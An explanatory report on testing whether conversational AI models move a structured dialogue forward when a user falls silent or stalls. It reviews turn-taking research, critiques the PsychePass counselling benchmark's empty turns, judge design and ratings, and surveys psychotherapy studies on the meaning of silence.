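# Testing whether a conversational model moves a dialogue forward when the user is silent or stalled

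## Reactive and proactive conversation, and what a silent user reveals

A conversational model is a language model that exchanges messages with a person, as ChatGPT and Claude do. Most such exchanges have no set structure. The person asks, the model answers, and the person decides what comes next. A structured dialogue, such as a counselling session, job interview or tutoring lesson, passes through stages, each with a goal that the speakers need to meet before the next stage makes sense. The counsellor, interviewer or teacher usually moves the dialogue forward. While the user is giving directions, it is hard to tell whether a model in that role is moving the dialogue forward, but it is easier when the user goes quiet.

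In an invented example, Dana and a model begin a problem-solving session with five stages: name the problem, list the options, compare them, choose a step, and review. Dana works evenings at a pharmacy and keeps missing a Tuesday night accounting class. They name the problem in a few turns (a turn is what one speaker says before the other speaks), then list three options: swap the Tuesday shift, ask the college for recordings, or move to the Saturday class. They should compare the options next, but Dana types nothing.

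### Why the model stays quiet too

In an ordinary chat product, the model does nothing while the user is silent. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) describes the mechanism. The model is part of a larger program that keeps the transcript. When the user sends a message, the program gives the model the whole conversation so far, formatted like a theatre script with speaker tags, and the model generates the next speech. No more computation runs until new text comes in. So a model that has told a user to take as long as necessary does not track the wait, and unless the program adds timestamps, it cannot distinguish an answer sent after ten seconds from the same answer sent after ten days.

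Shanahan and Singler were writing about the commercial systems of early 2024, and they noted that newer releases had already changed some of this. But the default has lasted. Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, still treats it as the standard contract of chat and points out that once the user stops typing, the system "loses its trigger" for taking part again. After two people say goodbye, either can reopen the conversation later, but a system that runs purely on user turns waits indefinitely.

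A system can message a silent user at a set time, though the message may be stale by then. Yang's example is a good-luck note for a job interview that has since fallen through. A heartbeat wakes the system at intervals so that it can decide whether to write. Some products now start work without a user turn. In *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), OpenAI conceded that ordinary chat "always puts the burden on you for the next step" and launched daily updates that ChatGPT begins on its own. OpenAI later replaced Pulse with scheduled tasks, and since August 2026, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, a new email or Slack message can trigger a task. The always-on assistants in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, also look for ways to help "before you ask". The examples there are mostly errands, such as claiming a refund when the price of a television drops,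 which is a different task from getting a half-finished lesson moving again.

A model can also compute during a silence without breaking it. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) proposes that a model use the idle time between turns to prepare, so that it can answer faster. The model would be working while Dana sat there, but Dana would still have to write first.

Yang notes that a wake-up guarantees the system another chance to decide, but the dialogue still stalls if the system chooses silence every time. (Yang's remedy is an adjustable limit on continuous silence, after which the system must write something as soon as its contact rules allow.) A conversation can therefore stall because the model never had a trigger, or because it had one and did not lead. A test can isolate the second cause by supplying the trigger. The tester sends the model an empty turn, meaning a user turn that gives the dialogue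 no direction, and looks at the response. An empty turn in which the user says or types nothing is a silent turn.

### Reactive and proactive replies

A reply is reactive when it responds only to what the user has asked or said. It is proactive when it takes a useful step that the user has not asked for. Researchers draw this line in different places. *A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2023) defines proactivity as the ability to create or control the conversation by taking the initiative and anticipating the effects, rather than only responding. This definition, based on control, is broad. The survey covers systems that negotiate prices or persuade people to donate to charity, where the system's goal may differ from the user's.

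*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a reply as proactive if it addresses a need that the conversation implies but the user has not stated. In one example, a user who has finished preparing for an event installation signs off and mentions loading the hatchback after work the next day. One model wishes the user a safe drive. Another suggests packing the car in reverse order of installation, so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first. Only the packing advice counts as proactive, and a closing line like "let me know if you need anything" never does.

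Moving a structured dialogue forward needs both ideas. The model has to take control of the conversation to open the comparison stage, and it has to do so to help with the problem Dana brought. If it filled the silence with a pitch for a paid accounting course, it would be taking the initiative in Deng and colleagues' sense, but it would not meet Harfi and colleagues' definition or help Dana.

### Leading the task and leading the talk

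Control of a conversation has two parts, turning the talk to a new matter and proposing what to do about it. Chu-Carroll and Brown separated them in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (1997), using an exchange between a student and an adviser. The student wants to take a course in natural language processing to meet a seminar requirement, and asks who teaches it. If the adviser only names Dr. Smith, the student keeps the lead. If the adviser answers that the student must take artificial intelligence first, the adviser raises a new matter but doesn't propose what to do about it. A fuller answer would also suggest taking distributed programming for the requirement and sitting in on the language course.

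Chu-Carroll and Brown distinguish *dialogue initiative*, the lead in deciding what the conversation is about, from *task initiative*, the lead in deciding how to get the task done. A speaker has task initiative when they directly propose actions. An adviser who only points out that a student is missing a prerequisite has taken dialogue initiative but not task initiative, because the student still has to find another plan.

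Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled 1,042 turns from planning dialogues about rail freight, in which one speaker played the manager and the other played the planning system. In about a quarter of the turns, one speaker held the dialogue initiative and the other held the task initiative. In all but four of those, the system had the dialogue initiative and the manager had the task initiative. These labels call for some caution because agreement among the three coders, measured by kappa, where 1 is perfect, was 0.69 for dialogue initiative and only 0.57 for task initiative. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. Chu-Carroll and Brown attribute the low agreement partly to kappa itself, which is unreliable when one label dominates, as it did here. Still, anyone who scores whether a model took the lead should expect people to disagree about task initiative.

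Under this distinction, a model in Dana's session could talk a lot without leading. It could respond to every silence with a friendly message like "Would you like more time?", which continues the conversation but doesn't advance the task, and never get past the list of options.

### Silent, stalled or gone

A silent user has sent nothing for a while and may be thinking, reading or looking something up. A stalled user is still present but no longer moves the dialogue on. For example, Dana might type "hmm" or "I see", a minimal reply that adds no new content. A user who has left is no longer present, perhaps because they closed the laptop and went to work.

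In plain text chat, the model cannot tell a silent user from one who has left, because both send nothing. A stalled user who keeps typing at least gives the model a trigger to reply and some evidence to use. Chu-Carroll and Brown list both audible silence at the end of an utterance and bare acknowledgements ("Yeah", "Ok", "Right") as cues that a speaker has nothing to add and may be handing over the lead. Acknowledgements were a much clearer cue. In their error analysis, dialogue initiative shifted after 193 of 199 acknowledgements, but after only 41 of 94 silences. The counts come from one set of spoken planning dialogues, so the exact ratio will not carry over to typed counselling or teaching. The direction seems right, though, and an "ok" from Dana would be a fairly plain invitation to go on, clearer than silence.

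### Pause, gap and lapse

Some of that ambiguity goes away once one looks at what came just before the silence. Conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk, has a standard account of this from 1974. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, set out rules that apply wherever a turn could end:

1. If the current speaker has selected the next one, for instance by putting a question to that person, then that person has both the right and the obligation to speak.
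2. If the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may carry on, and the rules apply again at the next possible ending.

The type of a silence depends on where it falls. A *pause* is a silence inside someone's turn, or before a selected speaker begins. A *gap* is the short silence after a turn that could be over, and speakers try to minimize it. When nobody has selected a next speaker and everyone keeps passing up the chance to talk, the silence becomes a *lapse*. Sacks and colleagues show lapses of 16, 14 and 90 seconds in a conversation between two people getting into a car and driving off. A gap can also become a pause if the person who spoke before it resumes, because the silence then falls within that person's turn.

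Now suppose the model's last message to Dana ended with "Can you think of any others?" The question selected Dana as the next speaker, so the silence is Dana's pause, and Dana may well be trying to think of a fourth option. Suppose instead that the message ended with "That gives us three options." Neither of them is now obliged to speak next, so the silence is becoming a lapse, and either could properly open the comparison. Because the user's turn is blank in both versions, a tester has to read the model's preceding turn to know what the silence means.

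Even a true lapse may need no repair. Hoey (2015), in *Lapses*, collected more than 400 of them from over 22 hours of video and found that people treat some as the right moment for talk to stop, some as allowable because another activity is going on, and some as a conspicuous absence of talk. In one case, a student hands an application form to a graduation counsellor, the greetings end, and the counsellor reads the form while the student leans forward and watches. Silence is appropriate there because reading the form is the next stage of the meeting. Dana might likewise be checking the Saturday timetable, but a text model has no view of Dana, whereas the student could see the counsellor reading.

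### Four replies to the same silence

Suppose a tester gives the model a silent turn after Dana's three options. It could reply in at least four ways.

| Reply | What the model might write | Effect on the session |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | "No hurry. I'm here when you want to go on." | Leaves both the talk and the task to Dana |
| Check in | "Are you ready to compare these, or would you like more time?" | Leads the talk and leaves the next step to Dana |
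| Repeat the question | "What other options can you think of?" | Leads the talk and keeps the session in the listing stage |
| Advance | "Let's compare the three. Which would cost you the most in lost pay?" | Leads the talk and the task, and opens the next stage |

Waiting looks odd in the table because real waiting would mean sending no message. A chat model normally produces some text when it receives a turn, so it has to use that text to show that it is waiting.

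The best reply depends on facts that the blank turn does not contain. If Dana has finished the list, a good helper would advance, and asking again for more options suggests that the first three were not good enough. Failing to advance in this case is a missed advance. If Dana was about to type a fourth option, moving to comparison interrupts her, which is a false advance. Waiting once does little harm. But if Dana has stalled and expects the model to say what comes next, waiting a second and third time leaves each of them waiting for the other.

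### Why ordinary tests miss this

Most tests of language models don't include a silent or stalled user. Harfi and colleagues point out that in the best-known benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), the user asks and the model answers. Multi-turn tests such as MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena follow the same pattern, since they score each turn against the user's explicit request.

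If Dana's session were run that way, the user's next message would be "Now compare them for me." That message moves the dialogue forward, so a model that would have continued on its own and a model that would have waited both write a comparison, and the better-written comparison scores higher. A high score is good evidence that the model can compare options, but no evidence about whether it would have started to without being asked.

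Harfi and colleagues built their own benchmark to go beyond explicit requests, and some of its scored turns come after the user has signalled that the task is done. But the simulated user always writes something (5 to 25 words even in the tersest styles), and the model scores by adding useful content. The packing advice for the hatchback is a good reply of this kind, but it doesn't move the conversation to a new stage.

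To test whether a model leads a conversation, the tester has to leave the user's turn empty so that the model has no request to answer. The test must include silences both before and after the current stage has met its goal. Otherwise, a model that moves to the next stage after every silence would look as good as one that does so only when the goal has been met.

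## A counselling test that leaves turns empty

In *PsychePass*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran language models through long counselling sessions with simulated clients and left a few of the client's turns empty to see whether the model would move the session forward by itself. This was a small part of a larger project to rank models on therapeutic competence. They scored twelve abilities, including Progression, which concerns moving the session forward. They posted the paper with the design, prompts and scores in January 2026, and published it that July in *Findings of the ACL*, a computational linguistics proceedings, with the same abstract.

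### The clients and their script

The 100 simulated clients are mostly school pupils aged 13 to 17. Chen and colleagues took anonymised cases from a Chinese online counselling platform, had language models expand them into detailed profiles, and chose 100 from a pool of more than 10,000. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model tuned for role-play, plays every client, and the sessions are in Chinese.

Each client follows a script with five stages, based on single-session therapy, which tries to get as much as possible out of one meeting. The sample script is for Li Hua, a perfectionist who likes plants:

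1. Turns 1–5 build trust. Li Hua describes a recent bout of self-reproach over forgetting to show gratitude.
2. Turns 6–10 identify the pattern. Li Hua talks about perfectionism as if it were a separate being.
3. Turns 11–25 reach the central conflict, including a habit of locking away sheet music as a punishment.
4. Turns 26–35 try out something new, using Li Hua's leaf collection to loosen the idea of perfection.
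5. Turns 36–40 review the session and end it with a plan: look at new sprouts when the urge comes to tear up the journal.

Before each turn, the test program rewrites the client's instructions to fit the stage, the turn number and the ability under test. To test Skill, the client might say they wish they could talk to their dead father face to face. A good counsellor would recognise an opening for the empty-chair technique, in which the client speaks to an imagined person in a chair. To test Memory, the client might mention "that conflict with my brother" to see whether the counsellor recalls it.

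Four empty turns bring each session to 44 turns, so each model takes 4,400 turns over 100 clients, 400 of them after an empty turn.

The general-purpose models get a very short prompt telling them to act as a professional counsellor talking to a client in distress, avoid markdown formatting, and keep replies to around 100 words. It does not mention the five stages, the length of the session or what to do if the client has nothing to say. To advance, a model has to infer that counselling sessions have stages and that one has just finished. This is a realistic demand, since few people explain the structure of a session to a chatbot before starting one. But a model that fails might have led the session well if the prompt had described the stages.

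Models built for counselling kept their own system prompts (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). Those prompts may well describe the stages of therapy, so the comparison with general models isn't quite like for like.

### What happens in an empty turn

Chen and colleagues leave several turns "empty without any driving" once a stage has clearly ended, and those turns "contain no script content". They don't specify whether the client says nothing in these turns or speaks without a script.

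How the program empties a turn matters because a language model, Doubao, plays the client. On an ordinary turn, its prompt has slots for the theme, the emotion, the memories, the way of speaking and any resistance, and ends with an instruction to write the next response in character. If the program blanked the slots but kept that instruction, Doubao would still write something. As Li Hua, it might say "I suppose so", or it might start a new story about the piano, which would move the session forward so that the counsellor only had to follow. If the program sent a blank message instead, the counsellor would face a real silence.

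The placement of the empty turns is also uncertain. Five stages have four boundaries, so four empty turns could mean one at each boundary. "Several turns" after a stage ends could also mean several empty turns in a row. That would be a harder test, because a counsellor who reasonably waits the first time has to decide whether to keep waiting.

Chen and colleagues give a sample client line for most of the abilities. For Progression, the client says "I think I finally understand why I get angry", which they label as a signal to move to the intervention stage. Noticing that signal is useful, but the client has practically announced that the stage is over, and the turn isn't empty. The Progression score may therefore combine replies to spoken cues with replies to empty turns, in unknown proportions. The paper's four worked examples cover Skill, Memory, Reframing and Discernment, so none of them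 shows a reply to an empty turn.

Another problem is that the script moves on regardless of what the counsellor does. If the counsellor misses the end of the first stage and keeps asking about gratitude, Li Hua still starts describing perfectionism when the second stage is due. A missed advance therefore has no lasting effect on the session, and a good one gains little because the client was about to change the subject anyway. The planned empty turns also all come after a stage has finished, so they cannot detect false advances.

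### How the judge compares two counsellors

Chen and colleagues have a judge model, DeepSeek-R1, read two counsellors' sessions with the same client and decide which counsellor did better, or call a tie. They don't mark each session out of five or ten because, they argue, such marks bunch together and fail to separate the models. The judge compares the counsellors on all twelve abilities in a single pass and also gives an overall verdict. Labels in the transcript mark which abilities it should focus on in each part. The exception is diversity, which concerns varied wording. They calculate it with Distinct-N, a formula that measures how many of the word sequences in a text are different from one another.

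Their pilot runs showed a strong position bias. The counsellor in the first position won 56.8% of comparisons and the one in the second won 37.5%, with the rest tied. For Progression, the split was 58.5% to 37.5%. Running each comparison twice, with the positions swapped, gives each counsellor the advantage once, but the individual verdicts still depend heavily on the order.

Chen and colleagues dealt with this by cutting the sessions into stages and interleaving them. The judge reads A's first stage, B's first stage, B's second, A's second, A's third, and so on, so that neither counsellor always comes first. The overall split narrowed to 47.4 against 46.0, and the split for Progression to 47.8 against 48.2. This is a large improvement, and interleaving is worth considering for anyone who uses a judge model to compare long dialogues.

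This fix may be particularly awkward for Progression. If the cuts follow the five stages, the judge reads B's move from the first stage to the second without a break, but reads two slices of B's session between A's first stage and A's second. At the next boundary, A's move is the unbroken one. Swapping A and B makes this fair to both, but the judge still reads half of the transitions with two slices of the other session in between.

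### The tournament and the ratings

Twelve models form 66 possible pairs. To reduce the number of comparisons for each client, Chen and colleagues used a Swiss-system tournament, a format common in chess in which each round pairs competitors with similar records. Four rounds of six matches require 24 pairings per client. Judging each pairing in both orders for all 100 clients takes 4,800 comparisons, which produce 57,600 verdicts across the twelve abilities. In a check with six models, the Swiss system needed 600 comparisons per model, while a full round-robin needed 1,000, and the final ratings did not differ significantly.

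In a Swiss tournament, good models mostly meet other good models, so a raw win rate partly reflects the opposition. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. It gives each competitor a rating *r* and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_A - r_B)/400}}$$

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. Chen and colleagues start every model at 100, calculate how likely the observed results would be, and repeatedly adjust the ratings to make those results more likely. A tie counts as half a win. This method fits all the results together, so the order of play doesn't affect the ratings as it does in ordinary chess, where ratings change after each game.

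The table shows the overall results alongside Progression and Diversity.

| Model | Overall rating | Win rate | Progression | Diversity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 143 | 82.30% | 191 | 134 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 138 | 75.48% | 163 | 148 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 | 75.01% | 165 | 92 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 126 | 69.67% | 135 | 133 |
| GLM-4.6 | 114 | 55.27% | 105 | 178 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 104 | 50.36% | 93 | 180 |
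| PsyLLM | 90 | 46.24% | 73 | 23 |
| SoulChat2.0 | 89 | 45.62% | 80 | 94 |
| Crispers-14B | 85 | 43.65% | 71 | 126 |
| PsycoLLM | 67 | 26.81% | 52 | 40 |
| Psyche-R1 | 61 | 20.93% | 40 | 25 |
| EmoLLM V3.0 | 44 | 4.77% | 26 | 22 |

All six general-purpose models scored higher on Progression than all six counselling models. Chen and colleagues attribute the overall gap to the specialised models' weaker reasoning, world knowledge and instruction-following. Training data could also contribute. SoulChat2.0 comes from *PsyDT* (2024), in which Xie and colleagues generated a large set of counselling dialogues for training. In the samples they print, the client keeps supplying new material until thanking the counsellor at the end. A model trained on dialogues like these would have seen few examples of how to respond when a client offers nothing.

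The companies behind the top models have since replaced them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro in autumn 2026, and newer generations have followed. The ranking dates from late 2025 and is now more useful as an example of how to score a model on leading a conversation than as advice on which model to pick.

Chen and colleagues don't report how often any model advanced to the next stage, which limits the score as a measure of leading. GPT-5.2's score of 191 means that the judge tended to prefer its handling of Progression to its rivals'. The model could have opened the next stage after 390 of its 400 empty turns or after 40. If two counsellors both ignored the end of a stage, the judge could still prefer the one whose reply was more graceful.

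The judge was probably weighing how well each counsellor steered the session rather than simply counting advances, because after interleaving it called a tie on Progression in only about 4% of comparisons. Each counsellor could make between zero and four advances after the empty turns, so equal counts should be fairly common. Steering is reasonable to score, but a developer can't learn from it whether the model will leave a silent user stranded.

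### An order, without the odds

Putting the ratings back into the formula gives badly wrong predictions of how often one model beats another. EmoLLM has an overall rating of 44. If it played each of the other eleven models equally often, the formula predicts that it would win about 41% of the time, but it won 4.77%. The Swiss pairings make the mismatch slightly worse, because EmoLLM should mostly have met other weak models, against which its predicted chances are higher. At the top, the same calculation predicts about 57% for GPT-5.2, which won 82.3%.

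Under the formula, a win rate as low as EmoLLM's corresponds to a gap of roughly 520 points between a model and its typical opponent, but the overall table spans only 99 points. The fitting may have stopped early, since every rating starts at 100 and moves away from that value. Chen and colleagues may also have used a different scale from the one they state. They don't comment on the mismatch.

The same caution applies to Progression. GPT-5.2 leads EmoLLM by 165 points, which by the formula gives EmoLLM a 28% chance of winning. That is hard to believe given EmoLLM's overall record. The order is much more credible, at least where the gaps are wide. The table has no margins of error, so Claude Opus 4.5's two-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro should count as a draw.

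### One general skill, or one general impression?

The Progression column looks very much like the overall column. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, where 1 means that they are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. For *n* competitors it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a competitor's two ranks. Progression differs from the overall order in only two places: Claude Opus 4.5 swaps with Gemini 3 Pro, and SoulChat2.0 swaps with PsyLLM. Four models are each one place out, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/1,716, or about 0.99. For Diversity the squared differences add up to 98, which gives about 0.66.

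The same calculation for the other ten abilities gives values from 0.89 (Empathy and Crisis) to 1.00 (Trauma, where the order is identical). So a model's rank on Progression adds almost no information beyond its overall rank.

This could be because a model that has one of these abilities tends to have the others. A model that keeps track of a 44-turn conversation will remember the brother, notice that a stage has ended and spot a chance to use the empty chair. Almost any sensible test would produce a similar order for models as far apart in ability as GPT-5.2 and EmoLLM.

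It could also be a halo effect, in which a judge's general impression colours the separate scores. The design allows this because DeepSeek-R1 reads everything and gives all its verdicts in one answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* instead has its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs, following earlier work that recommends this to protect against halo effects.

Diversity is the only ability the judge doesn't score, and its ranking differs most from the overall ranking. This looks like good evidence of a halo effect in the judge's scores, but the difference could also arise because vocabulary has less to do with counselling than the other eleven abilities do.

 

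The pilot runs are better evidence. Before interleaving, the counsellor in the first position did better on all eleven abilities the judge scores, while Diversity split evenly at 47.6% each. Position, which has nothing to do with counselling, was pushing eleven supposedly separate verdicts in the same direction. Interleaving largely removed that effect, but a polished style or a warm tone could also push them all in one direction, and interleaving doesn't correct for either.

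To check whether each ability gets an independent verdict, Chen and colleagues counted one-sided matches, in which one model wins on all twelve abilities. These typically made up less than 10% of matches between models of similar rank, and they take this as a sign that the verdicts are independent. The check is weaker than it looks, because the twelve may include the calculated Diversity score. If so, a judge could pick the same counsellor on every other ability, and the match would still not be one-sided whenever the other counsellor had the more varied vocabulary.

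Studies of judge models in other settings are more reassuring. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, notes that high correlations between scores don't prove a halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things. It compared the halo that remained in the scores of judge models and human raters on two sets of essays, and no judge model had more than the worse of the two humans. An earlier comparison in the same audit, with a different calibration, had suggested the opposite. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judge models separated four qualities of a summary about as sharply as experts did, though they grouped the qualities differently. These studies show that a halo is avoidable, but they don't show that *PsychePass* avoided it, because neither had a judge compare two long counselling sessions on twelve abilities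 at once.

PsyLLM's scores are the best sign that the judge made some distinction between the criteria. It scored 139 on Empathy, above GPT-5.2's 131, but only 73 on Progression. A judge going purely on overall impression would not have produced that profile, so the Progression score probably contains some information of its own, mixed with a good deal of general quality. An easy way to find out how much would be to show a judge only the replies to the empty turns, with enough of the earlier conversation to make sense of them, and ask only about Progression.

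### Agreement with two counsellors

Chen and colleagues also compared the judge with two professional counsellors, each with more than 1,000 hours of experience. The counsellors assessed 30 cases on four randomly chosen abilities per case, giving 120 judgements. Agreement is again reported as kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Models compared | Judge and first counsellor | Judge and second counsellor | Between the counsellors |
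|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both from the top six | 0.576 | 0.569 | 0.845 |
| Both from the bottom six | 0.748 | 0.765 | 0.879 |
| One from each half | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.959 |

The near-perfect agreement in the last row is the least informative, because a judge with only a rough sense of which model is better would also do well there. Between two strong models, agreement drops below 0.6. Chen and colleagues explain that the differences are subtle and that the counsellors also agree least in this group. But agreement among the counsellors is still 0.845, so trained people can see something in those sessions that the judge often misses.

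They don't break the results down by ability. If four of the twelve abilities were drawn at random for each of the 30 cases, Progression would come up about ten times, spread over three levels of difficulty. Even with separate figures, that would be too few to tell whether the judge recognises good leading.

### A client who only responds

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their clients mostly direct the sessions, which may limit how well the test measures a counsellor's leadership. They suggest a future version in which the client "serves as a passive responder" and the model has to lead the session and keep it going.

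That would fix the problem with the script. If Li Hua answered questions but never changed the subject, a counsellor who missed the end of the first stage would stay in it, and a tester could count how many of the five stages each model reached in 44 turns. But this still wouldn't test how a model handles silence. A passive client who answers every question gives the counsellor something new to respond to each time, so a model could get through the whole session by asking good questions and never have to decide what to do when no answer comes.

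## What silence means in counselling, teaching and interviewing

Counsellors face that decision many times in a session. Frankel, Levitt and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing silent processes in psychotherapy*, counted 1,503 silences of at least three seconds in 90 sessions, or about 17 per session. In ordinary conversation, people tolerate only about one second of silence, according to *Silence after narratives by patients in psychodynamic psychotherapy*. A counsellor who moved on at every silence would interrupt a lot of thinking, but waiting through them all would probably leave some clients stuck.

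### What clients are doing when they go quiet

Early studies looked for a link between the length of pauses in therapy and how well the therapy went, with inconclusive results. For *Sounds of silence in psychotherapy* (2001), the psychotherapy researcher Heidi Levitt instead had seven clients listen to parts of a recent session that contained pauses of three seconds or more, and asked them what had been going on for them. Levitt sorted their answers into seven kinds of pause, which she later grouped as productive, neutral or obstructive.

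| Group | Kind of pause | What the client is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | Emotional | Feeling something strongly |
| Productive | Reflexive | Thinking over something they have said or realised |
| Productive | Expressive | Looking for the right words |
| Neutral | Mnemonic | Trying to remember something |
| Neutral | Associational | Moving to another subject |
| Obstructive | Disengaged | Withdrawing from the conversation |
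| Obstructive | Interactional | Thinking about the therapist, or what the therapist wants |

Several of these could explain Dana's blank turn. She may be trying to remember whether the college records its lectures (mnemonic), looking for a way to say that she can't afford to lose the Tuesday pay (expressive), or wondering whether the model expects a fourth option (interactional). Opening the comparison stage would interrupt her in the first two cases but help in the third, because it would show her that three options are enough.

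The classification is based on only seven clients, but it has held up fairly well. Frankel and colleagues report high agreement between raters, and between raters and clients, so an observer can often tell the kinds of silence apart. Raters have an advantage over a model in a live session, though, because they can read what the client said after the silence.

### Productive and obstructive silences

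Frankel and colleagues compared silences in therapy sessions from the three clients with the best outcomes and the three with the poorest in a trial of client-centred therapy for depression. The good-outcome pairs of client and therapist had more emotional, expressive and highly reflective silences, and fewer disengaged and interactional ones. All 1,503 silences came from these six clients, so the study is smaller than it looks.

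*Mind the gap* (2018) is more convincing. It covers 70 people with bulimia who received either two years of psychoanalytic therapy or 20 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Coders found 6,236 pauses in 175 sessions, with more in the psychoanalytic treatment. Clients who did well had a higher share of productive pauses, especially in the middle of treatment, and a lower share of obstructive ones, especially towards the end. *A study of silent disengagement and distressing emotion in psychotherapy* is smaller, covering 52 sessions. It found that disengaged silences predicted worse scores on a depression questionnaire but did not significantly predict scores on a broader outcome measure.

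The evidence doesn't show that therapists will get better results by encouraging productive silences. Clients who are already improving may have more to reflect on, and those whom therapy isn't helping have good reason to disengage. *Mind the gap* found that frequent pauses and a high share of obstructive ones were also associated with insecure attachment, a wary or anxious way of relating to other people that clients usually have before therapy starts.

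Two silences of equal length can mean opposite things, which is useful for a tester to know. *Silences in Psychotherapy* (2023), a review of 33 studies covering 309 clients and 209 therapists, concludes that therapists do better when they respond to the function of a particular silence. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that therapists can identify that function.

### How therapists decide

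*Therapist use of silence in therapy* (Hill, Thompson and Ladany, 2003) surveyed 81 therapists about one occasion when they had stayed silent. The therapists' main reasons were to help the client reflect, encourage the client to take responsibility, let the client express feelings, avoid interrupting the flow of the session and convey empathy. While silent, they watched the client, thought about the therapy and showed interest. They said they would use silence with clients who were actively solving a problem, but not with very disturbed clients.

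Dana is solving a problem, so most of these therapists would probably give her some time. But a silent therapist is still visibly paying attention. A text model can't lean forward or nod, so Dana can't tell whether it is waiting for her or the connection has dropped. According to *The Shifting Sound of Silence* (2023), therapists in earlier research generally wanted a sound working relationship before they used silence, and they typically explained to clients how they used it. A model could easily give a similar explanation by telling Dana at the start that she can take as long as she likes and type "next" when she wants to go on.

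Even a skilled therapist may not know what a silence means until it ends. Knol, Koole and colleagues (2020), in *How Speakers Orient to the Notable Absence of Talk*, studied 74 silences in three sessions with one depressed patient. Each silence followed a murmured "mh mh" from the therapist, which invites the patient to carry on. In one, the patient said she recognised traits of both her parents in herself, the therapist murmured, and neither spoke for 13 seconds.

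The next turn determined what such a silence meant. It marked the end of the topic if the next speaker changed the subject, and a pause within the topic if they continued it. Occasionally one of the speakers commented on the silence, and the two treated it as a disruption only in those cases. So when a model breaks Dana's silence by comparing her options, its reply helps make that silence the end of her list. This is one reason to score whether a reply looks forward or back, as well as whether it is helpful.

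Minimal replies are a less reliable cue to take the lead in therapy than in the rail-freight planning dialogues that Chu-Carroll and Brown studied, where an "ok" nearly always came before a change in who led the talk. *Withdrawal ruptures in adolescents with borderline personality disorder psychotherapy* found that pauses became more common when the patient withdrew from the therapist, and began to increase before the withdrawal. Minimal responses, which the researchers count as a form of withdrawal, were associated with even more pausing. A run of "ok"s from a teenager may therefore mean that they are withdrawing, and moving quickly to the next stage could make things worse. This matters for tests like *PsychePass*, whose simulated clients are mostly teenagers.

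### Who should choose the direction

Therapists also disagree about whether leading is their job in the first place.

Carl Rogers, who founded person-centred therapy, held that clients are the best judges of what hurts and what direction to take. The therapist offers acceptance, empathy and honesty, and trusts the client to find a direction. On this view, steering clients teaches them to rely on others for answers they could have found themselves. A person-centred session is a user-led process, meaning that the user, here the client, sets the topic, pace and direction. If Dana goes quiet after listing her options, she still decides what to do next, and she might want to talk about why she works every Tuesday.

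William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing for people who are ambivalent about a change, such as drinking less. They describe its style as guiding, which lies between directing and following. A good guide finds out where the person wants to go and then uses expertise to help them get there. The counsellor steers towards the person's own reasons for change and leaves planning until the person seems ready, because people who are pushed too early tend to argue for staying the same. A guiding reply to Dana might propose the next stage but let her refuse, such as "You've found three possibilities. Would it help to look at what you'd give up with each one?"

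Advocates of structured protocols point out that sessions are short. In standard cognitive behavioural therapy, the therapist and client check the client's mood, agree on an agenda, review the homework, work through the agenda and set new homework. This structure keeps the first topic raised from taking up the whole hour, and it teaches clients a method they can later use alone. Advocates don't think the therapist is taking over, because the client helped set the agenda. If Dana agreed to five stages at the start, opening the third follows that agreement.

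Counsellors who hold these positions would respond differently to the same silence, and more careful scoring won't resolve the disagreement. A tester who marks a person-centred model down for not advancing the dialogue is judging it by the standards of a different approach to counselling. Still, not every silence is good, even when the counsellor is committed to following the client. The clients in Frankel and colleagues' study were all in client-centred therapy, and the pairs with poor outcomes still had more disengaged silences.

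The client's temperament matters too. Reactance is a tendency to resist anything that feels like a threat to one's freedom, such as being told what to do. Larry Beutler and colleagues have long argued that therapists should be less directive with highly reactant clients and can be more directive with others. In *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* (2018), Beutler, Edwards and Someah pooled 13 controlled studies with about 1,200 patients. Matching directiveness to reactance improved outcomes by around 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect for psychotherapy.

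That figure deserves some caution because it comes from only 13 studies, several of them run by Beutler's own group. The studies also classify whole treatments or therapists as more or less directive, rather than individual replies to a silence. But the direction of the effect is plausible. Some users in Dana's position might welcome "Let's compare the three", while others might find it irritating.

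### How quickly good counsellors move on

The best large-scale evidence on moving through stages comes from *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016). It covers 80,885 text-message conversations that 408 counsellors held over a year at an American crisis service. Afterwards the service asked each texter, "How are you feeling now? Better, same, or worse?" About 19% answered, and the researchers counted "better" as a success.

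From the 113 counsellors who had enough rated conversations, they then compared the 40 most successful with the 40 least successful. Individual success rates ranged from 66% to 86% in the top group and from 42% to 59% in the bottom group.

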